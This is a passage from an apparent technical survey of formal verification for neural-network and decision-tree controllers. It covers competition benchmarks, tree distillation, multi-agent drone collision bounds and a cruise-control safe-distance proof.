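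As with y, the remedy is to keep the action as a function of the state. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. It combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the physics, which are polynomials with an added error margin. This greatly reduces the error but does not remove it, and a wider set usually produces more new error because more ReLU inputs can change sign. If the set grows by just 1% per step, it is 1.6 times as wide after 50 steps and about 145 times as wide after 500. Eventually it overlaps the unsafe region, even though no real run goes there, and the proof fails.

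If the proof fails for the whole starting set, splitting the set into smaller pieces and verifying each one separately can make it succeed. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten pieces per variable, the tool must run 10,000 times for four variables and a trillion times for twelve.

### Results for closed loops

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, has a category for neural controllers in closed loops. In the 2026 edition, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) each attempted some or all of 12 benchmarks on the same server (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The systems had 2 to 12 state variables, and the controllers had at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Runs lasted 0.4 to 40 simulated seconds.

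These are the results for six of the benchmarks, one of which has two differently trained controllers. A time means the tool proved the requirement.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
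| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | not proved | no result | not proved |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | smaller start set only | not proved | no result |

On ten of the twelve benchmarks, at least one tool either proved the requirement or found a run that breaks it. For example, three tools each took less than seven seconds to show that the airplane controller can leave its safe region. In another of the ten, a vertical collision-avoidance task, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools only checked fixed rules for picking one, so their proofs don't cover every choice the pilot could make.

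The navigation results are the most informative for comparing controllers because both networks have the same architecture and task, steering a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The standard network was trained on single states and the robust one on sets of uncertain states. CORA verified the robust network about 180 times faster than the standard one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the robust one. Training can evidently make a network much easier to verify without changing its size.

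Results for the quadrotor varied widely between tools. CORA proved the requirement in half a minute, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking the starting range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its width, even though simulations suggested that the controller was correct.

The number of state variables doesn't reliably predict difficulty either, since the two unsolved tasks have only four each. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so error can grow over 500 steps. CORA succeeded only when each starting range was cut to 40% of its original size. For docking, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear requirement, a speed limit that rises with distance from the other craft. But CORA's reachable set also grew uncontrollably over time, so the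 requirement is probably not the whole explanation. The starting margin is also very small. At the nearest starting point, the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403. JuliaReach completed the proof once its developers halved the range of starting velocities, which made the margin much wider.

immrax was often the fastest tool, at 0.12 seconds for cruise control, but it solved a different problem. It assumes that the network updates its action continuously instead of at intervals. Under that assumption the single-pendulum controller breaks its requirement, whereas the other three tools proved that it meets the requirement with intervals. A proof or a violation can therefore depend on a timing detail that has nothing to do with the network's weights.

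Progress since the previous year was mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered the same 12 benchmarks with five tools, the four above and NNV. The four returning tools solved nearly the same problems as before. JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote part of its software, and its time for one double-pendulum controller fell from 40 minutes to 14.

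### Replacing a run with a single step

We can sometimes avoid the build-up of error by finding a set of safe states and proving that one control step from anywhere in the set always ends inside it. Every run that starts in the set then stays safe forever. The proof covers only one step, so tools that check a network alone can handle it if the controller and the physics are written as a single larger network.

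Two VNN-COMP benchmarks are close to this idea. One contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables, each with a trained network that marks out the safe set. The other concerns stability, meaning that the system settles towards a target state, and has only 275 parameters. It models the physics with a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, so a proof carries over to the real aircraft only as far as the imitation is accurate. The approach also depends on a suitable set existing, and finding one can be harder than checking it. Still, it seems a more promising way to verify long runs than slightly tightening each step of a reachability calculation.

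### How the competitions choose and tune

Neither competition samples its problems from controllers in use, so the share of problems solved is weak evidence of how many real controllers these tools could verify. At VNN-COMP, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating tool teams vote for it. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed four of the 16 in 2025, one of them with collaborators. Selection can also make the problems harder, since that team removed image problems that a basic version of its method could already solve. At ARCH-COMP, participants agree on the tasks in an open forum, and Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that the compromises may favour some tools. They describe the event as a survey of existing tools rather than a ranking.

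The developers also run their own tools and adjust them to each task. CORA's team tuned its settings for every ARCH-COMP benchmark, and JuliaReach's team split the starting sets by hand into 12 to 240 boxes where one box was too coarse. The published times cover the final run but not the work of finding settings that succeed. An engineer with a new controller would also have to find those settings, probably with less knowledge of the tool. However, NeuralSAT, which its developers say needs no tuning, came second at VNN-COMP.

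There is little evidence for multi-agent systems. Three of the 12 ARCH-COMP tasks include a second vehicle, but none of these vehicles reacts. The car in front brakes in a fixed way, the intruding aircraft holds its course, and the target spacecraft in the docking task is passive. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP's problem format could refer to only one network at a time, so checking a property of two interacting controllers would require merging them into one network. Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025) announced a new version, which may have lifted this restriction.

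Neither competition runs decision trees or hand-written rules on the same tasks as neural controllers. Schilling and colleagues verified their quadrotor tree in minutes on a laptop, and CORA took 33 seconds on a 64-core server for a quadrotor network. We can't tell from these times which kind of controller is easier to verify, because the computers and requirements differed and the amount of tuning behind each figure is unknown.

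## Trees and networks verified on the same control task

The competitions leave out decision trees, so evidence on whether trees are easier to verify than networks has to come from studies that examine both on the same task. Most of these studies follow the approach in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which is to train a network, distil it into a tree and verify the tree instead. Bastani and colleagues claimed that this scales orders of magnitude better than verifying a network.

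### How VIPER trains a tree

A simple way to distil a network into a tree is to record the network's actions over many runs and fit a tree to the data. However, the tree's small mistakes lead it into states that the network never visited, so the data contain no examples of them. DAgger, an older method, addresses this by collecting states from runs of the current tree, labelling each with the action the network would take there, adding them to the data and fitting a new tree.

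VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, also takes into account how much each decision matters. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as the network does. Let V(s) be the total if it acts as the network does from the start. Each state gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. Suppose a car is 200 metres behind another, and the total reward is 100 if it keeps its speed and 99 if it brakes. At 20 metres, the total is 90 if it brakes and 0 if it does not. The weights are 1 and 90, so VIPER draws the second state 90 times as often when it picks training examples for the next tree.

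An example from the same paper shows why this works better than copying as many of the network's actions as possible. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The largest reward is through an exit near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network goes left and takes the exit. A controller that always goes left differs from the network in only one state, but it misses the exit and earns nothing, while one that always goes right differs almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward. Fidelity, the share of tested states in which a distilled controller picks the same action as the original, is therefore a poor guide to performance.

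Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the distilled controller can lose, but the proof relies on a type of learning algorithm that does not exist for decision trees. VIPER is a heuristic version that trains a series of trees and keeps the one that performs best in tests. A perfect test score doesn't establish that the tree is safe, so the tree still needs to be verified.

### What the VIPER proofs cover

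The best-known comparison uses the Atari game Pong. VIPER distilled a network that played perfectly into a 769-node tree that also played perfectly, using seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle. For five random states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how large an error in these numbers could be before the tree changed its action. Each calculation took just under 2.9 seconds. Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

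The gap is large, but the two controllers were not the same. The original network took images as input, so Bastani and colleagues trained a separate network on the seven numbers for Reluplex to check. Reluplex was also an early tool, and network verifiers have improved a lot since 2018. The tree check could have been faster too, because it required solving a small optimisation problem for every leaf, while the box method of Chen and colleagues needs only one pass through the tree. More importantly, each proof covers only one decision in one state. Bastani and colleagues did not prove that the tree never loses at Pong, and could not have, because they had no model of the game's physics.

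Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node decision tree never loses a simplified game in which a wall replaces the opponent. Because the game can go on forever, they divided it into rounds and checked whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If that holds for every starting state, the tree never loses. Z3, a general-purpose solver for formulas that combine logic with arithmetic, found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it, although the tree had played perfectly in 50 test games. By studying the counterexample, Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, which were to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the affected region or to lengthen the paddle. With either repair, the proof succeeded in under five seconds.

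The original network did not make this mistake, so distillation introduced it. Only the repaired tree has been verified, and nobody knows whether the network has other faults. This case is good evidence that readability has a practical benefit, because an engineer can add a test to a small tree by hand, while fixing a network usually requires retraining. It is weaker evidence that trees are quicker to verify, because Bastani and colleagues did not try to verify the network.

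The other task was cart-pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. A tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) achieved a perfect score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but the proof covers only the first 10 steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability. The network and its tree both kept the pole up, but neither was stable. They therefore distilled a second tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, from a classical model-based controller. Proving that this tree is stable near the upright position took 3.9 seconds. All the states the proof covers fall in the same leaf, so it is a proof about one linear formula and would have worked just as well without the tree.

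### The quadrotor comparison

Schilling and colleagues' 177-node tree controls a quadrotor and imitates a network that Ivanov and colleagues verified in 2019. The quadrotor must follow a planned path without leaving a corridor. When verifying the network, Ivanov and colleagues had to split the set of starting states into 16 parts to control the approximation error, and each part took 10 to 59 minutes. Schilling and colleagues verified the tree for the whole set at once.

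The paper's text gives 6.5 minutes for verifying the tree, but its results table gives 84 seconds, averaged over ten runs. The figures also differ for cart-pole (40 and 15 seconds) and mountain-car (16 and 7 seconds), in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Random variation is unlikely to explain differences this large, so the figures may come from different software versions or settings. If the 16 parts ran one after another, verifying the network took between about 3 and 16 hours, which is about 25 to 670 times as long as verifying the tree.

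Even the lower figure is impressive, but it can't all be credited to the tree. The two teams worked four years apart and used different software. The controllers also behave differently, because Schilling and colleagues fitted the tree to only 500 recorded decisions of the network and limited it to eight actions. A slightly different route may itself make a controller easier or harder to verify.

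Schilling and colleagues' method does have one advantage over VIPER's proofs, because it also computes the states between control steps. VIPER's proofs check the state only at each step, so they would miss a craft that leaves the corridor and comes back between two steps.

### The same controller as a network and as a tree

In all of these comparisons, the tree and the network behave differently. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, remove this difference by converting a network into a tree that picks the same action for every input. Their experiment is the most informative of these about whether trees are easier to verify, because any difference in verification time must come from how the controller is written down and how the solver handles it.

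The tree first tests which ReLUs are active, then uses the resulting linear formula to pick the action. Drone A's network from the first section has two ReLUs, max(0, 1 − g) and max(0, 3 − n), so there are four cases:

| | g at least 1 | g below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n at least 3 | v = 1 | v = g |
| n below 3 | v = n − 2 | v = g + n − 3 |

Two tests, one on n and one on g, determine which case applies. If g is at least 1 and n is at least 3, v is always positive, so the tree can end in an "advance" leaf. In the other cases, it needs further tests for the sign of v. The networks that Chang and colleagues convert choose the action with the highest score, so the last tests in the resulting trees compare pairs of scores instead. At each node, the algorithm solves small linear programs to check which branches an input can reach, and leaves out the others.

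This kind of tree is less readable than VIPER's. In the bottom-right case, the tree has to compare the sum g + n with 3, and for a larger network it would compare weighted sums of all the inputs. The leaves are no longer boxes, so the fast method for ordinary trees doesn't apply.

The number of leaves can also grow quickly. Chang and colleagues prove that it is polynomial in the width of the network's layers, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs and layers. By a standard formula from geometry, one layer of 32 ReLUs can divide the input space into at most 529 regions with two inputs (as in mountain-car), about 41,000 with four (as in cart-pole), and about 1.3 billion with 14 (as in the drone grid). Every conversion in the experiments took less than a minute.

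Chang and colleagues then verified both versions with the same solver, which they had built themselves. One approach encodes the whole run as a single formula. For mountain-car, they tried this on a network with one hidden ReLU and on the equivalent three-leaf tree. The proof took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for runs longer than 38 steps with the network, and longer than 64 with the tree. On cart-pole, the solver could not verify any controller of either kind beyond 10 steps within that time. This approach can therefore verify longer runs with the tree, but solving time still grows steeply, even for what is probably one of the smallest controllers anyone has tried to verify.

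The other approach is reachability analysis with a new box after every one or two steps. This is less precise but takes much less computation, and it completed 200 steps for mountain-car and 25 for cart-pole. Verification was up to 21 times faster for the trees than for the networks on mountain-car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole, and the speedup was larger for networks with more layers. A likely reason is that the formula for a network needs an extra variable for every ReLU at every step, and a constraint that the ReLU is either active or inactive. The conversion to a tree works through these cases once, in advance, and discards the impossible ones.

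These are the best available estimates of the effect of the representation alone, but they depend on the solver. Specialised network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already split cases and drop impossible ones efficiently, so they might gain less from the conversion. Chang and colleagues left a wider comparison with such tools to future work.

Their result also weakens the case for replacing networks with trees. Because the two are equivalent, an engineer can get the faster proof by verifying the tree and still run the network, as Chang and colleagues suggest.

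### Tree ensembles and logical formulas

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, compares networks with ensembles of trees trained to imitate them. Predicate abstraction groups states by which of a list of conditions they meet, then works out which groups can lead to which. Suppose drone A flies towards a parked drone n cells ahead. A state is "far" if n is 3 or more, "near" if n is 1 or 2, and "collided" if n is 0. A moves at most one cell per step, so it can't go directly from far to collided. To go from near to collided, it would have to advance from a near state. The verifier finds that the controller never does this, so no path leads to a collision.

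If there is a path to an unsafe group of states, the verifier checks whether a real run follows it. If none does, the verifier adds a condition that divides the states into smaller groups and tries again. The method turns a question about whole runs into many questions about single decisions, which are often manageable for ordinary ensembles.

The tasks were planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, a logistics problem from Airbus, and steering a small robot without hitting walls. Jain and colleagues found that the ensembles were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify than the networks and performed similarly. This is a better comparison than the quadrotor one because the surrounding method was the same, although the solver for single decisions was different and the ensembles only imitated the networks. The result is not really evidence for transparent controllers,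 because a sum of many trees can be as hard for a person to follow as a network.

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, applied the same method to controllers built from logical formulas. A formula neural network first turns the state into yes/no features, such as "x is 3" or "y is at most 5". Each unit in the next layer combines some of these features with "and" or with "or". An action's score is a weighted sum of the units that are true, and the controller picks the highest-scoring action available. Each formula can be short, but the tested controllers had between 128 and 512 units, so a whole decision is harder to follow than a single formula.

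The verifier was run on 26 planning tasks, most with more than 100 million states, with a limit of 24 hours for each proof. It reached a verdict for only 5 of the original networks, compared with 12 of the formula networks trained to copy the original network's choice of action and 16 of those trained to copy its scores for all actions. In two cases the time fell from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds to 43, and the verifier found both formula networks safe.

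These counts overstate how well the formula networks did. For each task and type of training, Putrich and colleagues trained 12 versions with different settings and counted the one with the best verdict, but they had only one version of each original network. Most of the verdicts were "unsafe", and the verifier proved only four of the score-copying formula networks safe, the same number as for the original networks. The score-copying networks were also often much worse at their tasks, with the share of runs that reached the goal falling by as much as 70 percentage points. However, the choice of solver put the formula networks at a disadvantage, because the verifier used the general-purpose solver Z3 for them and a specialised one for the original networks.

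### Retraining trees on failed proofs

When a proof fails, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses the failed proof to retrain the tree. Its verifier splits sets of states among the tree's leaves, much as Schilling and colleagues' verifier does, until a piece touches the unsafe region or the run ends. VESPA then traces the failing piece back 10 steps on cart-pole, or to the start of the run on mountain-car. Half of the new training runs begin there and half begin from the usual starting states. After retraining, the verifier checks the new tree, and VESPA keeps it only if the proof gets at least as far as before on cart-pole, or covers more starting states on mountain-car.

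To find out how much the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues also ran the same loop with all training runs starting from the usual states. Both versions aimed for a proof over 200 steps:

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average score, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
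| Mountain-car: runs ending in a safe tree, out of 60 | 0 | 53 | 46 |
| Mountain-car: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Most of the improvement came from retraining and keeping the best tree rather than from the counterexamples. The counterexamples did save time, since two rounds with them achieved as much on cart-pole as ten without. They may also help more than the table shows, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 cart-pole runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the 48 without, which cut the proofs short. No cart-pole tree had a proof covering all 200 steps, and the average score fell considerably. On mountain-car, the trees became both safer and better at the task.

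König and colleagues also checked six cart-pole trees with average scores close to the maximum, three of them made with VIPER. None was proved safe for 200 steps, and the proof for one stopped after 27. A proof can stop even when the tree is safe, but two of the VIPER trees did fail in actual runs. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so even a test with thousands of runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

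All six trees passed a check of the first 10 steps, the same length that Bastani and colleagues covered in VIPER's cart-pole proof. A proof that short can't distinguish these trees from one that stays safe for the whole run, which limits how much weight we should give it.

König and colleagues say their cart-pole proofs cover a period about nine times longer than earlier proofs for trees. This comparison leaves out a proof by Schilling and colleagues that a tree keeps the pole up forever. They showed that after some time the system only returns to states they had already checked. But their tree had only five nodes, while the trees of König and colleagues had up to seven levels of tests, and the starting states may also have differed.

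VESPA has no neural controller for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether trees are easier to make safe than networks. König and colleagues note that other researchers have already used counterexamples from verifiers to repair networks.

### Size, software and easy tasks

Some of the advantage that these studies attribute to trees comes from their small size. Bastani and colleagues also distilled their Pong network with plain DAgger, which needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 769 for VIPER. The same robustness calculation took 36 to 40 seconds per state for the DAgger tree and just under 3 seconds for the VIPER tree. Although both trees played equally well, the one with about ten times as many nodes took at least twelve times as long to analyze.

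Putrich and colleagues found something similar for formulas. When they built the yes/no features from conditions in the planning task instead of listing every value of every variable, the average rule became about five times smaller, and there were 5 fewer timeouts for one type of training and 11 fewer for the other. Kohler and colleagues found that smaller networks are also quicker to verify, so size may explain much of a small tree's lead over a large network.

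The choice of software matters at least as much. JuliaReach, the general-purpose tool that got stuck on the trees of Schilling and colleagues, handled the first four of 25 control periods on cart-pole in 22 seconds but never finished the fifth. Their own program, which is built on JuliaReach but uses the tree's structure, finished the whole proof in at most 40 seconds. In the experiments of Jain and colleagues, a solver designed for tree ensembles was at least ten times faster than two general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems. These differences are as large as most of the reported differences between trees and networks, so we can learn little about the controllers from a comparison that uses a specialised tool for one side and a general or outdated tool for the other.

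The tasks were also easy, at least for the single trees. One test is enough to balance a pole for 200 steps, and the trees that Schilling and colleagues verified had between five and nine nodes, except for the quadrotor tree. They acknowledge that these tasks are relatively simple and don't require a tree. Their preliminary attempt at the harder swing-up task failed.

Harder tasks may also need much larger trees, which would remove the advantage of small size. Bastani and colleagues distilled a neural network controller for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, into a tree with 9,757 nodes. The tree scored 4,014, slightly below the network's 4,189, but they did not report proving any property of it.

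## Proofs about whole teams of agents

The proofs for trees and networks on the same control task each cover a single controller. These methods don't extend directly to a team, because the number of sets a verifier may have to track grows exponentially with the number of agents. To address this, researchers have tried replacing the agents' networks with trees and checking the agents two at a time, analysing the networks directly, and extending a proof about two agents that follow a hand-written rule to any number of such agents.

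### From drone networks to a collision probability

In a paper accepted for the robotics conference IROS 2026, Farooq and Iqbal study the grid drones described at the start. Their four-stage method distils the drones' networks into trees and checks the trees with PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance.

Farooq and Iqbal begin by choosing the inputs for the trees. A tree that uses only the 14 numbers a drone observes picks the same action as the network in 78.2% of states. They therefore compute 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target or the number of different messages received. Spatial features raise this agreement to 89.4%, communication features to 94.7%, and task-progress features to 97.9%.

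Next, they fit one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded decisions. They weight every decision equally, whereas VIPER gives more weight to those where a mistake does more harm. The trees for five drones have about 1,800 internal nodes each. The 97.9% is their fidelity on 20,000 held-out decisions.

The third stage turns the trees into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state. The trees' tests have to use whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent because squared distances on a grid are whole numbers. The randomness comes from the drones' starting cells and from the leaves. At each leaf, the drone takes the tree's action with a probability estimated from how often the network agreed there (0.94 on average), and otherwise takes a different action at random.

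Finally, PRISM calculates the risk for each pair of drones. Every collision involves a pair, so the risk for the team is at most the sum of the risks for all pairs:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

This is the union bound, and it holds even if the collisions are correlated. Five drones form 10 pairs, so if each pair had a risk of 0.03%, the team's risk would be at most 0.3%. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and the same risk per pair gives a bound of 1.35%, which is above the 1% limit even if the true risk is lower. The method therefore becomes less useful as the team grows.

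The other drones still affect each pair through their messages and movements. Farooq and Iqbal replace them with a random process based on 1,000 further runs. They sort a drone's situation into 48 types by region of the grid, number of neighbours and distance, and estimate what the drone does next in each type.

| Drones | Pairs | Fidelity | Verification time | Collision risk from the union bound | For comparison |
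|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 18 min | 0.12% | 0.10% with all drones in one model |
| 5 | 10 | 97.9% | 52 min | 0.3% | 0.2% in simulation |
| 7 | 21 | 96.8% | 3 h 46 min | 0.41% | 0.38% in simulation |

For five drones, the model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five safety requirements. It failed one that required at least a 50% probability of the drones capturing all three targets within 200 steps (the probability was 43.8%), and another about drones taking on different roles.

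Two details of these results are puzzling. Another of the 18 requirements is that the drones capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70%. The paper counts this requirement as met, but there are only three targets and a run lasts at most 200 steps, so this seems to be the same event as the one with a probability of 43.8%. Farooq and Iqbal also report about 160,000 reachable states for each pair and explain the low number by the limits on movement and the deterministic physics. But two drones already have 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations of positions, which leaves no room for states that differ only in messages or captured targets.

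Farooq and Iqbal also tested two kinds of networks that send continuous signals instead of one of 128 codes. These networks did the task about as well, but fidelity fell to around 85%, and verification for five drones took about three hours. A designer can therefore make a neural team easier to verify with this method by limiting it to a small set of messages.

### How far the result carries over to the networks

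PRISM checked a model of the trees, but the aim is to show that the networks are safe. Farooq and Iqbal give a bound that connects the two. If a tree and its network agree at every step, the run is the same under both, so a collision that happens only under the network requires at least one disagreement. If they disagree on a share ε of decisions and the run has H steps, the probability of any disagreement is at most Hε. Therefore

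network's risk ≤ tree's risk + Hε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. To keep the network's risk below 1%, disagreement would have to be at most (0.01 − 0.003)/200, or 0.0035%. That is about one decision in 29,000, which a test set of 20,000 is too small to confirm. Trees with about 4,200 tests still disagree with the network on 1.7% of decisions, so larger trees do not solve the problem. The bound also covers only one drone's decisions. A run of five drones stays the same only if all five trees agree with their networks, so disagreement would need to be about five times rarer still.

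The sampled neighbours are another source of error. Farooq and Iqbal allow an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, which adds up to 1.68 points for the 21 pairs of a seven-drone team. This alone exceeds the 1% limit, and adding the estimated risk of 0.41% gives 2.09%, although they state that the total would be well below the limit. The allowance may be too pessimistic, since 0.08 points is how much the whole team's risk changed when they halved the data for the neighbour model. But one comparison doesn't rule out a larger error.

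Even if the 0.3% figure is correct, it is an average over random starting positions. If one start in 400 always led to a collision, it would add only 0.25 percentage points to the average, but an attacker who could choose the start could cause a collision every time. Farooq and Iqbal state that their result doesn't cover clustered or adversarial starts, or starts near the edge of the grid. It doesn't cover hostile drones either, because the neighbour model comes from runs in which every drone cooperates.

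The best evidence about the networks comes from 10,000 simulated runs with the original controllers. Drones collided in 0.2% of these runs, compared with 0.3% in the tree model, and left the grid in 1.8%, compared with 2.1%. They captured all the targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with 43.8%. Only 7% of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred within two cells of another drone, which helps explain why the collision rates are so close. The simulation is good evidence that collisions are rare from random starts, but it did not require the trees. The trees mainly help an engineer trace the paths that lead to collisions and recalculate the risk for other starting positions without distilling the networks again.

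As one repair, Farooq and Iqbal propose that PRISM use a 99% confidence interval for each estimated probability and calculate the worst case. They expect this would raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8% and take two to three times as long. It would address the sampling error but not the disagreement between trees and networks. Another option is to give each drone a contract, for example that it sends an avoidance message with probability at least 0.9 when another drone is within three cells. For larger teams, they suggest verifying groups of nearby drones together, so that the union bound has fewer terms. They also recommend monitoring the drones in operation.

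### Verifying the networks themselves

Verifying the neural network directly avoids the gap between tree and network. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues did this in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* for agents that perceive through a neural network and choose actions by conventional rules. They translated questions about a limited number of steps into mixed-integer linear programs, optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such a program can represent a ReLU network exactly, because a variable that is either 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is active.

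*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) extends direct verification to teams of recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. A drone might use one to remember where it last saw a target. The paper proves that an algorithm can always decide whether such a team meets a requirement over a fixed number of steps, provided that the networks and the physics are piecewise linear. Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, as it is for a single decision tree in a closed loop.

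Their software first tries to bound the networks' outputs and uses integer programming when the bounds are too loose. One of their examples shows why memory makes the bounds worse. A memory value z starts at 0, and at each step the network reads two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

z(t+1) = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + z(t))

The first inner term can never exceed the second, so z always remains 0. But if we bound the two terms separately, the first can be as large as 1 and the second as small as 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. An integer program gives a bound of 0 because it uses the same x₁ and x₂ in both terms. However, every step adds more variables, and the search can grow exponentially.

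Hosseini and colleagues also proved some properties over unlimited time, but only for single agents. For example, they proved that a network with two layers of 16 recurrent units keeps a pole balanced forever when the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright. Each proof took between 5 and 12 seconds. For a network with one layer of 32 units, some checks exceeded the 10,000-second computation limit.

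The team experiment was much more limited. Two or four agents, each with a network of two layers of eight recurrent units, had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps coming back to one, but they didn't check for collisions. The checks covered at most nine steps, and the time they took grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The paper's formulas and results seem to conflict. As written, the formula for staying at a landmark implies the one for coming back, yet the paper reports that the first holds and the second fails. The labels may have been swapped.

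### Neural teams of any size

A proof for a team of four agents doesn't cover a team of five. Methods that cover every team size have existed for more than a decade for agents without neural networks. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) uses cutoffs, which are team sizes beyond which adding agents can't change the verification result. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of proving that two agents are never in a restricted area together, however many agents there are.

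*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) takes a similar approach to agents with neural perception and written action rules. To check a property of two agents, the method models those two individually and represents all the others by a single "zero-one" agent, which records which states at least one of the others occupies, but not how many agents are in each. The missing counts don't matter because each real agent reacts only to which actions occurred, not to who performed them or how many did. If a safety property holds both in this model and in a team of just the two agents, it holds for teams of every size, but only over a fixed number of steps.

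The test case is a game in which agents guard a colony. An agent starts with 3 health points. It loses 2 points by guarding and regains 1 by resting, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. The network has two hidden layers of four ReLUs and determines from an agent's health whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may then guard or rest.

Kouvaros and colleagues found that both agents in a team of two can survive for two steps but not three, while two given agents in a team of three or more can survive for at least five. These results show only that survival is possible. The stronger requirement, that the agents survive whatever the volunteers choose, fails after one step because everyone may rest. The experiment therefore produced no safety proof for a team of any size, and some checks timed out after an hour even though the network was tiny.

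The method also doesn't apply directly to drones or cars, because they have to react to the position of a particular neighbour. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) says that the formal foundations for teams that combine neural and symbolic parts are still limited.

### A safe distance for two cars

The 2011 proof by Loos, Platzer and Nistor in *Adaptive Cruise Control* covers any number of cars and any length of time. It starts with two cars on a straight lane. The follower has position x_f and speed v_f, and the leader has position x_l and speed v_l. No car accelerates faster than A. In an emergency, every car can brake with a deceleration of at least b, and none can brake harder than B. Each car receives accurate information and can react at least once every ε seconds.

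A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. The follower is safely behind the leader if it is behind it now and

x_f + v_f²/2b < x_l + v_l²/2B

The left side is where the follower stops if its brakes are as weak as the model permits, and the right side is where the leader stops if its brakes are as strong as possible. If this condition always holds, the cars never collide.

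The controller also has to allow for the time before it can react again. In the worst case, the follower accelerates at A for ε seconds, travels εv_f + Aε²/2 in that time, and then has to brake from a higher speed. Adding the extra distance gives the condition that the controller checks:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

If the condition holds, the follower may choose any acceleration its engine and brakes allow. If not, it must brake at a rate of at least b, or stay where it is if it has already stopped.

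Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared and ε = 0.5 seconds. The cars are safe if the gap is more than 33.75 metres, but the follower must brake unless the gap is more than about 55 metres. If every car could brake at exactly 8 metres per second squared, about 19 metres would be enough. Much of the 55 metres is therefore needed because each car's braking power is uncertain, and a platoon could run with shorter gaps only if that power were known more precisely.

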